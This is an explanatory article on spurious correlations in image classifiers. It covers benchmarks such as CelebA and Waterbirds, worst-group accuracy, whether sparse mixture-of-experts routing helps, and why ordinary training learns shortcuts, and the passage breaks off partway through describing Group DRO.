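# Spurious correlations in image classifiers and whether sparse expert routing helps avoid them

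## What is a spurious correlation, and what does sparse routing change in a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that learns to label pictures by training on a set of already labeled ones, called the training set. A spurious correlation is a link between some feature of the pictures and the label that holds in the training set but not in the conditions where the classifier has to work. A classifier that relies on such a link can score well in testing and then fail where the link doesn't hold.

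Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Patch-level Routing in Mixture-of-Experts is Provably Sample-efficient for Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a smile detector on celebrity photographs in which 95% of the smiling people had black hair and 95% of the unsmiling people had blond hair. A network can label these photographs correctly from the mouth, or get 95% of them right from the hair alone, and the labels don't show which rule the researchers intended. Accuracy on test photographs was lower than for networks trained without this spurious correlation between hair and smiling. The paper nonetheless claims that a network that passes only selected pieces of an image to specialised sub-networks can avoid learning such correlations.

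The problem also occurs outside faces and small networks. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) catalogued 124 spurious correlations for testing large vision-language models (systems that take both pictures and text). In one example, a model infers that a person is wet because they are standing near a lake.

### Core, spurious and irrelevant features

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other. Machine-learning researchers more often mean that the correlation fails to carry over to new data. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition, while 126 objected to correlations that don't carry over. A correlation can be spurious in the first sense but not the second. The height of the tides is correlated with the brightness of the night because the moon's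 phase drives both. A statistician would call that link spurious, but it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. For classifiers, the important question is whether the correlation still holds where the model is used.

On that basis there are three kinds of feature to keep apart.

| Kind of feature | Linked to the label in training? | Linked to the label wherever the model is used? | In the smile detector |
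|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Yes | Yes | Shape of the mouth |
| Spurious | Yes | No | Hair colour |
| Irrelevant | No | No | A grey backdrop, equally common behind smiling and unsmiling people |

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) instead distinguishes core from spurious features by whether they are part of the object. A core feature is always part of the object, such as a dog's limbs, while a spurious feature tends to appear alongside it. This definition works well for dogs but less well for smiling, since hair is as much a part of a person as the mouth is.

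Which features count as core depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a classifier meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which should ignore the lake in the background. If the task were to classify the habitat, the lake would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one. Similarly, hair is the spurious feature in the smile detector, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used the same collection of celebrity photographs with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature.

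The difference between spurious and irrelevant features is easier to miss, but it is important. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, gives a formal test that helps distinguish them. Write $P(y)$ for the share of training examples with label $y$, and $P(y \mid a)$ for that share among examples with attribute $a$. If the two numbers differ, the attribute carries information about the label. Suppose that half the training faces smile and that every face has either black or blond hair. If $P(\text{smile} \mid \text{black hair})$ is 0.95 and $P(\text{smile})$ is 0.5, hair color is highly informative. For the grey backdrop both numbers are 0.5, so it carries no information about the label. Lowering error on the training set therefore strongly favors using hair color but, apart from chance fluctuations, does not favor using the backdrop.

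The shape of the mouth passes the same test as the hair. The test can identify irrelevant features, but it cannot separate core features from spurious ones, which requires knowing what happens outside the training set.

A toy experiment by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, shows all three kinds at once. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons always in the other two corners. White pixels were useless as a cue because both shapes contain them. Shape was the intended cue, but the network learned location. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around. An ordinary test set could not have exposed the fault because it is a random sample of the same data as the training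 set, so the location rule and the shape rule give the same answers on it.

Machine-learning papers often call spurious features "irrelevant" too. Bell and Wang quote one that describes such features as predictive of the label in the training data but "irrelevant to the true labeling function". Here "irrelevant" means irrelevant to the task, and these features belong in the spurious row of the table, with the hair. Chowdhury and colleagues use the word both ways in the smile-detector paper. They assume in their mathematical model that class-irrelevant patterns are spread equally over both classes, like the grey backdrop, but in their summary of findings they write of "class-irrelevant patches that are spuriously correlated with class labels". The model's assumption rules out such patches, so a proof that a network drops patches like the backdrop does not by itself establish anything about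 hair.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

To measure how much a classifier relies on a spurious feature, researchers sort the test images into groups. A group is all the examples that share one combination of label and spurious attribute, so two labels and two hair colours give four groups. The minority groups are those in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label (here, smiling blonds and unsmiling people with black hair), and they are usually rare in training.

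Average accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right. A group therefore counts in proportion to its size. Worst-group accuracy ignores size and takes the lowest score. In the notation of Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, for a classifier $f$ and groups numbered from 0 to $G-1$,

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \{0, \dots, G-1\}} \text{Acc}_g(f),$$

where $\text{Acc}_g(f)$ is the number of images in group $g$ that $f$ labels correctly, divided by the number of images in $g$.

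The following invented figures compare three smile detectors on 2,000 test photographs in which smiling has the same 95% link to hair as in the training set. The first detector uses only the hair, the second uses both the hair and the mouth, and the third uses only the mouth, which it sometimes misreads.

| Group | Images | Hair only | Hair and mouth | Mouth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, black hair | 950 | 100% | 98% | 90% |
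| Smiling, blond hair | 50 | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| Not smiling, black hair | 50 | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Not smiling, blond hair | 950 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| **Average accuracy** | 2,000 | 95% | 94.4% | 90% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 40% | 90% |

Of the three detectors, the hair-only one has the highest average accuracy and the mouth-only one has the lowest, but the order is reversed for worst-group accuracy. Choosing by average accuracy would therefore select the hair-only detector, which doesn't use the smile at all.

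Real gaps are of a similar size. Sagawa and colleagues trained standard image networks in the usual way, by minimising average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure answers) over the training set. On the hair-colour task, the network reached 94.8% average accuracy but 41.1% in its worst group. The smallest group, blond men, supplied 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. On Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. Both networks scored at least 99.9% in every group on their training images, so the gap appeared only on new images.

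Worst-group accuracy has its own weaknesses. The spurious attribute must be identified in advance, so a classifier that relies on an attribute nobody listed can still score well. Estimates for the smallest groups are also noisy. For a group of 50 images with a true accuracy of 40%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The score also depends on which images are in each group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method's worst-group performance dropped by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed.

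### The mixture-of-experts layer

Most image networks are dense, meaning that they apply all their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to every input. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one part of such a network with several parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small learned function, the router or gate, that sets how much each expert contributes. For an input $x$ and $E$ experts the output is

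$$\text{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{E} g_i(x)\, e_i(x),$$

where $e_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it.

Say there are three experts, and each produces a single number, with positive numbers counting towards "smiling". For one input, the router computes the weights 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the experts would produce 3, 5 and −4. In soft gating, every expert processes every input and only the weights differ, so the output is $0.2 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-4) = 3.7$. In sparse routing, only the selected experts have to run. Under top-1 selection, the layer keeps the largest weight and sets the others to zero, so the output is $0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$ and the first and third experts don't have to run.

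The purpose of sparse routing was to save computation. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) described layers with up to thousands of experts, only a handful of which run for any one example, so a network can hold far more parameters for roughly the same amount of computation. The idea of mixing experts dates from the 1990s, when every input went to every expert. The large sparse versions appeared first in language models.

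*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2021) brought sparse routing to large-scale vision with a model called V-MoE. V-MoE is a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into a grid of square patches and processes them as a sequence, with some of its dense layers replaced by expert layers. One version with 3.4 billion parameters took about half as much computation to train as a large dense model with 656 million. It scored slightly higher on the pre-training data (57.65% against 56.68%) and slightly lower after further training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs (87.41% against 88.08%). The largest V-MoE had almost 15 billion parameters and reached 90.35% on ImageNet. Riquelme and colleagues argued for the design on the basis of computation and scale, not spurious features.

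The earlier layer selected experts first and then rescaled their weights to add up to 1. When it selected only one expert, that expert's weight was always 1, whatever the router computed, so training could adjust almost nothing in the router. In V-MoE, Riquelme and colleagues rescale the weights before selecting, so the 0.7 in the example stays 0.7, and the router can learn from the error on the label through that weight.

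### What a router can and cannot leave out

Older routers treat the whole image as one unit. They can send images of blond people to one expert and images of dark-haired people to another, but they cannot separate the hair from the mouth within an image. A router that works on patches can send the patch with the hair and the patch with the mouth to different experts.

They also differ in how patches are matched with experts. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, distinguishes "token choice" from "expert choice"; for images, a token is a patch. Under token choice, the layer selects the top few experts for each patch, so every patch gets an expert unless the experts' fixed capacity runs out. Under expert choice, the layer selects the top few patches for each expert, and a patch not selected for any expert gets none. With 16 patches and four experts that take two patches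 each, at least eight patches go unprocessed. The smile-detector paper used expert choice, with a separate router for each expert.

Soft gating sends everything to every expert, which may not hurt general performance. *Routers in Vision Mixture of Experts* (2024) compared routers on vision tasks and found that expert choice generally beat token choice, and that soft mixtures generally beat sparse ones for the same computation. Its soft mixtures are a variation on the soft gating above, in which each expert receives weighted blends of patches. If sparse routing has a special advantage against spurious features, it presumably comes from not sending everything to every expert.

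A router might learn to pass on patches showing the mouth and drop those showing the hair, and V-MoE gives this hope some support. Riquelme and colleagues argued that "most background patches can be dropped" without harming classification, and built a routing method that ranks patches by importance and skips the lowest. Their model stayed competitive with a dense one while its experts processed only 15–30% of the patches. But those tests measured overall accuracy, and a patch can be dispensable there simply because it is irrelevant, like a grey backdrop. V-MoE's residual connections also still carry a skipped patch's information around the expert layer to the layers after it.

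The opposite intuition is that sparse routing could do worse than a dense network, because the router is trained on the same photographs and labels as the rest of the network. In those photographs, hair predicts the label 95% of the time. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) describes ordinary training as favouring a spurious attribute when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the core feature. If that holds for routers too, the router will select the patches that contain hair. Each expert has only a few places, so the router may drop the patch that shows the mouth.

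## How are spurious correlations built into CelebA, CIFAR-10 and other benchmarks?

To test whether a network avoids a spurious feature, researchers need images where they know what that feature is. CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, came with labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes, so researchers could look for attributes that were correlated. For Waterbirds, they created the correlation by pasting birds onto backgrounds. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, has only class labels, so researchers alter the images to add a spurious feature. The benchmarks differ in how accurate a network can be using the spurious feature alone, so the same score can mean different things on different benchmarks.

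### CelebA: hair colour and gender

In the standard CelebA task, the network classifies people as blond or not blond, and gender is the spurious attribute. The 162,770 training photographs divide as follows.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |

Women make up 94% of the blond people but only 52% of the others. Being a man is strong evidence against blond hair, since only 2% of the men are blond, but being a woman is weak evidence for it, since only 24% of the women are. A network given only the person's gender could do no better than answer "not blond" every time, which is right for 85% of the photographs. To do better, it has to use the hair. Gender probably matters most in borderline cases, where the same pale hair might count as blond on a woman but not on a man.

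Blond men are only 0.85% of the CelebA training photographs. A network that got all of them wrong and everything else right would have a training accuracy of 99.15%. Raising accuracy on non-blond women by one percentage point would add about 716 correct answers, roughly as many as getting half of the blond men right. Minimizing average loss therefore does little to favor the improvement on blond men.

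Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, report 95.5% average accuracy and 44.6% in the worst group for ordinary training on this task, within four points of Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 results. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, removed all 1,387 photographs of blond men from the training set. Their ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, then classified 35.5% of blond men correctly. The two networks were trained differently, so the nine-point gap is only a rough guide. Still, the results suggest that ordinary training gains little from those photographs, and that some of what a network learns about blond hair on women carries over to men.

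Researchers have used other pairs from the same 40 attributes, such as heavy makeup and gender, or smiling and hair colour in the smile detector.

### Waterbirds and other backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by combining birds from one collection of photographs with scenes from another. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

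In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird type in 95% of the training images in each class. A network that used only the background would therefore classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly. In CelebA, a network couldn't predict hair colour this well from gender alone.

Some researchers make the task harder by removing the two minority groups from the training data, so that every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the images and numerical labels would be exactly the same if the task were to classify the background. To learn to classify the birds, a network therefore needs something other than these images and labels, such as a suitable architecture, earlier training or extra information about what a bird is.

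Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, ran ordinary training on both versions, starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained on other images. Several recent results for ordinary training are below.

| Training data | Source | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Roder and Schweighofer | 93.6% | 74.9% |
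| Waterbirds | Luo and colleagues | 90.8% | 73.2% |
| Waterbirds | Liu and colleagues | 90.7% | 64.9% |
| Waterbirds, no minority groups | Roder and Schweighofer | 68.4% | 33.4% |
| Waterbirds, no minority groups | Liu and colleagues | 74.8% | 46.4% |

The 240 minority images make up only 5% of the training set, but removing them cut the worst-group score by more than half in Roder and Schweighofer's experiment. Kim and colleagues removed only the 56 waterbirds on land and kept the 184 landbirds on water. Their ResNet-50 scored 48.4% on the removed group.

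Training on Waterbirds may not be the only source of the problem. Roder and Schweighofer also tested CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of pictures and captions, without training it on Waterbirds. It scored 60.0% on average and 31.5% in its worst group. CLIP may have picked up a link between birds and habitats from its own training data, or it may just be bad at sorting these birds. Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, scored 70.6% in its worst group when told to ignore the background, but its score dropped significantly without that instruction.

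Spawrious is a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. In its "one-to-one" version, each breed has its own background in 90% of its training images, and the remaining 10% show a background that all the breeds share. The test images put each breed on a background that it never had in training. In the "many-to-many" version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another pair, and the two groups of breeds swap backgrounds at test time. The training backgrounds therefore narrow the choice to two breeds but don't identify which one. This partial correlation still hurts accuracy. On the hardest many-to-many version, Roder and Schweighofer's ordinary network scored 74.9% on average and 51.3% in the worst group.

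### Adding a spurious feature to CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, each 32×32 pixels. The simplest way to add a spurious correlation is to give each class its own type of image corruption, such as blur or added noise. Corrupted CIFAR-10, introduced in a 2020 paper on a correction method called Learning from Failure, does this for most images in each class and gives the few remaining images another class's corruption. Papers on this benchmark call images with their own class's corruption "bias-aligned" and the exceptions "bias-conflicting".

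De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, used versions in which 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5% of the training images are bias-aligned. Write $\rho$ for that share and $C$ for the number of classes, which is also the number of corruptions. If the exceptions are spread evenly, each combination of a class with a wrong corruption makes up

$$\frac{1-\rho}{C-1}$$

of the class. With $\rho = 0.995$ and $C = 10$, this is about 0.056%, or fewer than three images out of 5,000. There are 90 such groups. By comparison, even the 56 waterbirds on land look plentiful.

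The test set has no correlation between corruption and class. A network that relied only on the corruption would get about one test image in ten right, the same as guessing. This allows a definition of reliance that doesn't use a worst group. De Moura Matos and colleagues call a network biased if the mutual information between its predictions $\hat{Y}$ and the spurious attribute $B$ differs from that between the true labels $Y$ and the attribute, which in practice usually means

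$$I(\hat{Y}, B) \gg I(Y, B).$$

Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one variable from another. On this test set, the mutual information between class and corruption is zero, because knowing that an image shows a truck doesn't help you guess its corruption. If you can infer the corruption from the network's answers, the network must have used it.

Other papers test only on the bias-conflicting images. A network that relied entirely on the corruption would get all of them wrong, whereas guessing would get 10% right. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports that existing methods trained without bias-conflicting images had very high accuracy on bias-aligned test images but often scored below chance on bias-conflicting ones.

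CIFAR-10S uses colour instead. Five of the classes are 95% colour images and 5% greyscale, and the other five are the reverse. The correlation looks as strong as in the mildest version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, but it reveals much less about the class. Knowing that an image is grey mostly narrows ten classes to five, so a network given only whether each image had colour could classify at most 19% of the training images correctly. The equivalent figure for Corrupted CIFAR-10 is at least 95%. A network trained on CIFAR-10S still has to use features of the object, and it is likely to confuse a grey cat with some other class that was usually grey.

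Both of these changes affect the whole image. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a local change, a faint 4×4-pixel patch covering 1.6% of the picture in the lower-right corner of the automobile images. The patch is present only in training, so the test measures how well ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, recognises automobiles without it. The test doesn't measure the effect of putting the patch on a frog, which would be closer to the minority groups in the other benchmarks.

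Collages of MNIST and CIFAR-10 put the two features in separate tiles, one showing a handwritten digit and the other a photograph. In training, both tiles predict the label. In each of the two test sets, only one tile predicts it, and the other comes from a random class. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trained a small fully connected network, which lacks the layers that image networks normally use to detect local patterns. It learned the digits, and when only the photograph predicted the label, it did no better than chance (10%). Such a network is weak at photographs anyway, so a ResNet might not fail as completely. Still, the researchers could shift the small network's reliance towards the photographs by changing only its activation function, the simple operation applied to each unit's output, so the choice of architecture can affect which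 feature a network learns from the same data.

The table below compares the correlations. The last column gives the best training accuracy a classifier could reach using only the spurious feature.

| Benchmark | Spurious feature | Strength in training | Accuracy from the spurious feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair colour | Gender | 94% of blond people are women | 85%, by always answering "not blond" |
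| Waterbirds | Background | 95% | 95% |
| Waterbirds, no minority groups | Background | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Type of corruption | 95% to 99.5% | 95% to 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10S | Colour or greyscale | 95% | 19% |
| MNIST-CIFAR collages | Digit tile | 100% | 100% |

### How the scores can mislead

The CelebA test set has roughly the same mix of groups as the training set, so a network that misclassifies most blond men can still average 95.5% accuracy. If blond men made up a quarter of the test photographs, a network that got 44.6% of them right could average at most about 86%. In the Waterbirds test set, by contrast, each kind of bird appears equally often on each background.

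Even on Waterbirds, papers compute average accuracy in different ways. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, while Roder and Schweighofer used the plain share of correct answers. A hypothetical network that gets 99% right in both majority groups and 70% in both minority groups would average 97.6% by the first method and 84.5% by the second. Sagawa and colleagues' 97.3% average for Waterbirds therefore isn't comparable with the 93.6% in the table above.

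Researchers also have to choose which version of a network to report, because training with different settings and stopping points produces many candidates. Many papers choose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set (images held back for this purpose), which requires group labels even if the training itself doesn't use them. Luo and colleagues list CelebA results for two correction methods with and without group labels for selection. Without them, worst-group accuracy falls from 81.1% to 40.6% for Just Train Twice and from 77.2% to 24.4% for Learning from Failure, both below the 44.6% of ordinary training. Each method's average accuracy in their table is identical with and without the labels, which is suspicious if different networks were selected, but the drops in worst-group accuracy are too large to dismiss. A method described as needing no group labels may therefore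 have relied on them to select the reported network.

According to *BiasEdit*, some earlier studies selected the network that did best on the bias-conflicting test images themselves. The reported score is then the best of several attempts at the test, so it overstates how well the method would do on new images.

Baseline results also vary a lot between papers. Worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on Waterbirds was 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper and between 64.9% and 74.9% in the three recent ones. On the medium one-to-one version of Spawrious, Liu and colleagues report 63.4% for ordinary training, while Roder and Schweighofer report 34.5%. These differences are much larger than the variation between repeated runs within each paper. A new architecture that beats ordinary training by ten points in one paper might not beat it in another, so a fair comparison needs a dense network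 trained and selected in the same way.

Some errors in the worst group are not due to the spurious feature. Liu and colleagues trained and tested a network on Waterbirds images with the background removed, and it scored 85.6% in its worst group, compared with 64.9% for their ordinary network. Removing the background therefore left about 14 of the ordinary network's 35 percentage points of error. Several correction methods scored above 85.6% on the full images, which Liu and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting to the benchmark. Removing the background may also have lowered the 85.6% score by making the images unfamiliar to a pretrained network.

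Labelling errors in CelebA cause a similar problem. Blond and light brown hair have no sharp boundary, and errors that hardly matter in a large group can make up a noticeable share of a small one. If 0.2% of the non-blond men were wrongly labelled as blond, they would add about 134 photographs to the blond-men group, nearly a tenth of it. A network that classified hair colour correctly would then lose about ten percentage points of accuracy in its worst group. The true error rate is probably not much higher, since the best method in Luo and colleagues' comparison reaches 88.9% accuracy in its worst CelebA group.

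The benchmarks also differ in where the spurious feature is. In Waterbirds, a mask can separate the bird from the background, so researchers can remove the background and see what changes. They can remove the digit from a collage just as easily. In CelebA, gender is visible in the jaw, the brows, the makeup and the length and style of the hair, so no mask can remove gender and leave the hair intact. The corruptions in Corrupted CIFAR-10 and the missing colour in CIFAR-10S affect the whole image, including the object. For a network that selects patches, Waterbirds and the collages are therefore much easier tests than CelebA hair colour or either of these CIFAR-10 variants.

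## Why does ordinary training learn the spurious feature, and what corrects it?

Ordinary training starts with weights near zero and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. Features that usually predict the correct label gain weight quickly, as do features with large values. A spurious feature can have both properties.

### Two features, starting from zero

Let the label $y$ be +1 for a smiling face and −1 for an unsmiling one. The core feature $x_c$ equals $y$, so it has size 1 and is always right. The spurious feature $x_s$ equals $3y$ in 95% of the training examples and $-3y$ in the other 5%. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers "smiling" if the total is positive. Multiplying the total by $y$ gives the margin,

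$$m = y\,(w_c x_c + w_s x_s),$$

which is positive when the answer is right. The loss on one example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$.

At zero weights every margin is zero, and the first step moves each weight in proportion to half the average of $y$ times its feature:

$$\text{core: } \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 = 0.5, \qquad \text{spurious: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.95\times 3 - 0.05\times 3) = 1.35.$$

With a learning rate (step size) of $\eta$, the margin after this step is $\eta(0.5 + 3\times 1.35) = 4.55\eta$ for the majority examples and $\eta(0.5 - 3\times 1.35) = -3.55\eta$ for the minority ones. The classifier now gets every minority example wrong, although the core feature alone would have classified them all correctly.

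Most of this is due to the size of the spurious feature. If it had size 1, its component would be 0.45, slightly less than the core feature's, and the model would classify the minority examples correctly. At size 3, the model would misclassify them even if the spurious feature matched the label only 56% of the time.

With a learning rate of 0.1, training continues roughly as follows.

| Step | Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority margin | Minority margin |
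|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 3.1 | −1.7 |
| 230 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0 |

After the first step, the minority examples account for only 0.04 of the average loss of 0.51, so training mostly keeps improving the majority. By step 50 the majority's loss is small, and the minority accounts for about two thirds of the total. The minority margin then starts to recover, and after about 230 steps the classifier classifies every example correctly. The spurious weight settles at about 0.49 and never returns to zero, while the core weight keeps growing more and more slowly.

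### Why longer training may not repair it

Unlike the example, real photographs contain details that occur in no other training image, such as a particular earring or a fold of cloth. A flexible network can use these details to classify each of the few minority examples correctly without giving the core feature more weight.

Suppose that each training example also has a private feature of size 10 that is zero for every other example. There are now two simple ways to give every example a margin of at least 1. One is to set the core weight to 1 and everything else to 0, in which case the squared weights add up to 1. The other is to set the spurious weight to 1/3, which gives the majority a margin of 1 and the minority a margin of −1, and then give each minority example a private weight of 0.2 to make up the difference. With $n$ minority examples, the squared weights add up to

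$$\tfrac{1}{9} + 0.04\,n.$$

That is 0.31 for 5 minority examples and 2.11 for 50. When a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly, long training by gradient descent tends towards the solution that reaches a given margin with the smallest weights. It would therefore favour memorising over the core feature if there are 22 or fewer minority examples, and the core feature if there are more. A mixture of the two needs smaller weights than either alone, but the balance shifts in the same way. The private features are useless on new images, so a classifier that memorised its minority examples will fail on new minority examples.

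This may explain why the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 were almost perfect on the minority training images but not on new ones. Once a network fits the minority images this well, the loss on them is close to zero, so they have almost no further influence on training.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a more general version of the argument. They trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits, with a two-valued spurious feature added to each image. They found that the smallest weights that separate the digits get larger as the number of training images grows. Fitting only the minority images therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting all the images. The solution with the smallest weights uses the spurious feature for the majority and only enough of the core features to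 fit the minority. They call this a geometric skew.

Write $r$ for the size of the smallest core-only weights that fit the minority, divided by the size of those that fit everything. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, the spurious weight in the final classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the spurious feature then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, so an example whose margin was 1 is misclassified. As $r$ approaches 1, the upper bound forces the weight to zero.

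Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a "statistical skew", which is the slow recovery in the table above. In data without a geometric skew, the influence of the spurious feature relative to the core one shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. To isolate this effect, they took a balanced set of images and copied the majority images until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copying adds no new points to fit, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature than those trained on the balanced set, both on digits and on CIFAR-10 images with a coloured line added.

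If memorising is part of the problem, a network with more parameters might do worse. In a second paper, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa and other colleagues found that larger models can do worse on minority groups. The same could happen with mixtures of experts, which add parameters with little extra computation. However, Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the mathematical example in that paper uses a core feature that only partly predicts the label, so a classifier has a legitimate reason to use the spurious feature as well. Models can also be made larger in different ways, and Teney and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network's width changed its capacity but not its preference for some solutions over others.

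### Simplicity and availability

In the two-feature example, both features are equally simple, since a single threshold on either one gives an answer. Real features can differ in simplicity. For example, detecting blond hair probably takes less computation than recognising a smile.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight cuts the best decision boundary needs. If all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, one cut is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, it takes four. They built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, then shuffled features between examples to see which ones a network used. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the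 complex features made no difference, even when there were 249 of them.

They found the same thing with images that stacked a handwritten 0 on a car or a handwritten 1 on a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, used only the digit. One of the four, GoogLeNet, told the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy without the digits, so the photographs weren't too hard for it.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to the smile detector, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and the complex ones 100% of the time. Small fully connected networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on test data, when 100% was possible. Combining the answers of several independently trained networks produced a classifier that still ignored all the complex features. Having several sub-networks is therefore not enough to make them learn different features.

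The weakness of this account is that it's hard to say what counts as a simple feature in an ordinary photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues themselves only hypothesize that real spurious features are simple.

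*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). Availability is broader than simplicity because it also includes size, like the factor of 3 in the example above. In the paper's artificial data, the core feature was right 90% of the time. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues compared each network's reliance on the less predictive feature with that of the best possible classifier, which should use it to some extent.

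Linear models were relatively unbiased, which is consistent with the two-feature example, where the classifier eventually recovers. Adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function produced a bias, and deeper networks were more biased. In an image test, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less reliable. This may partly explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does.

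These accounts can all be true, but they suggest different remedies. Balancing the groups removes the statistical skew and adding new minority images reduces the geometric one, but neither makes a smile easier for the model to detect in a photograph. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simplicity can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's images are harder for the model than another's.

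### Changing the activation function

If networks prefer certain features because of how they are built, a different design might prefer others. In the collage experiments by Teney and colleagues, the small network that learned only the digits used ReLU, a standard activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers then searched for other activation functions, each represented as a curve through about 50 adjustable points.

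The search's inner loop trained a fresh network on the ambiguous collages with the current activation function. The outer loop measured that network's loss on separate collages in which only one tile predicted the label, and adjusted the activation function to reduce it. Teney and colleagues ran the search once for each tile and got two activation functions, one that shifted the network towards the digits and one towards the photographs. Shah and colleagues had reported that the simplicity bias held across activation functions, but those were presumably standard ones that hadn't been tuned to overcome it.

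The shift towards the photographs was limited, however. Accuracy on them stayed below that of a network trained on data where only the photographs were informative, and with enough further training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. The search also needed collages in which the correlation was broken, because without them the researchers could not have told which of the two activation functions was better.

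### Reweighting and Group DRO

The most direct correction is to make the minority count for more. In group reweighting, researchers label each training image with its group and multiply its loss by a number inversely proportional to the size of that group. Alternatively, they can draw images from every group equally often. In the two-feature example, each minority example would count 19 times as much as a majority one. The two halves of the spurious component then cancel,

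$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.5\times 3 - 0.5\times 3) = 0,$$

while the core component is still 0.5. The spurious weight stays at zero throughout training.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, write its aim in a form equivalent to

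$$\min_f \max_q \sum_g q_g\, L_g(f),$$

where $L_g(f)$ is the average loss of classifier $f$ in group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on whichever group has the highest loss, so the classifier has to minimise the loss of its worst group. In practice, training repeats three steps:

1. Compute the average loss of each group in the current batch of images.
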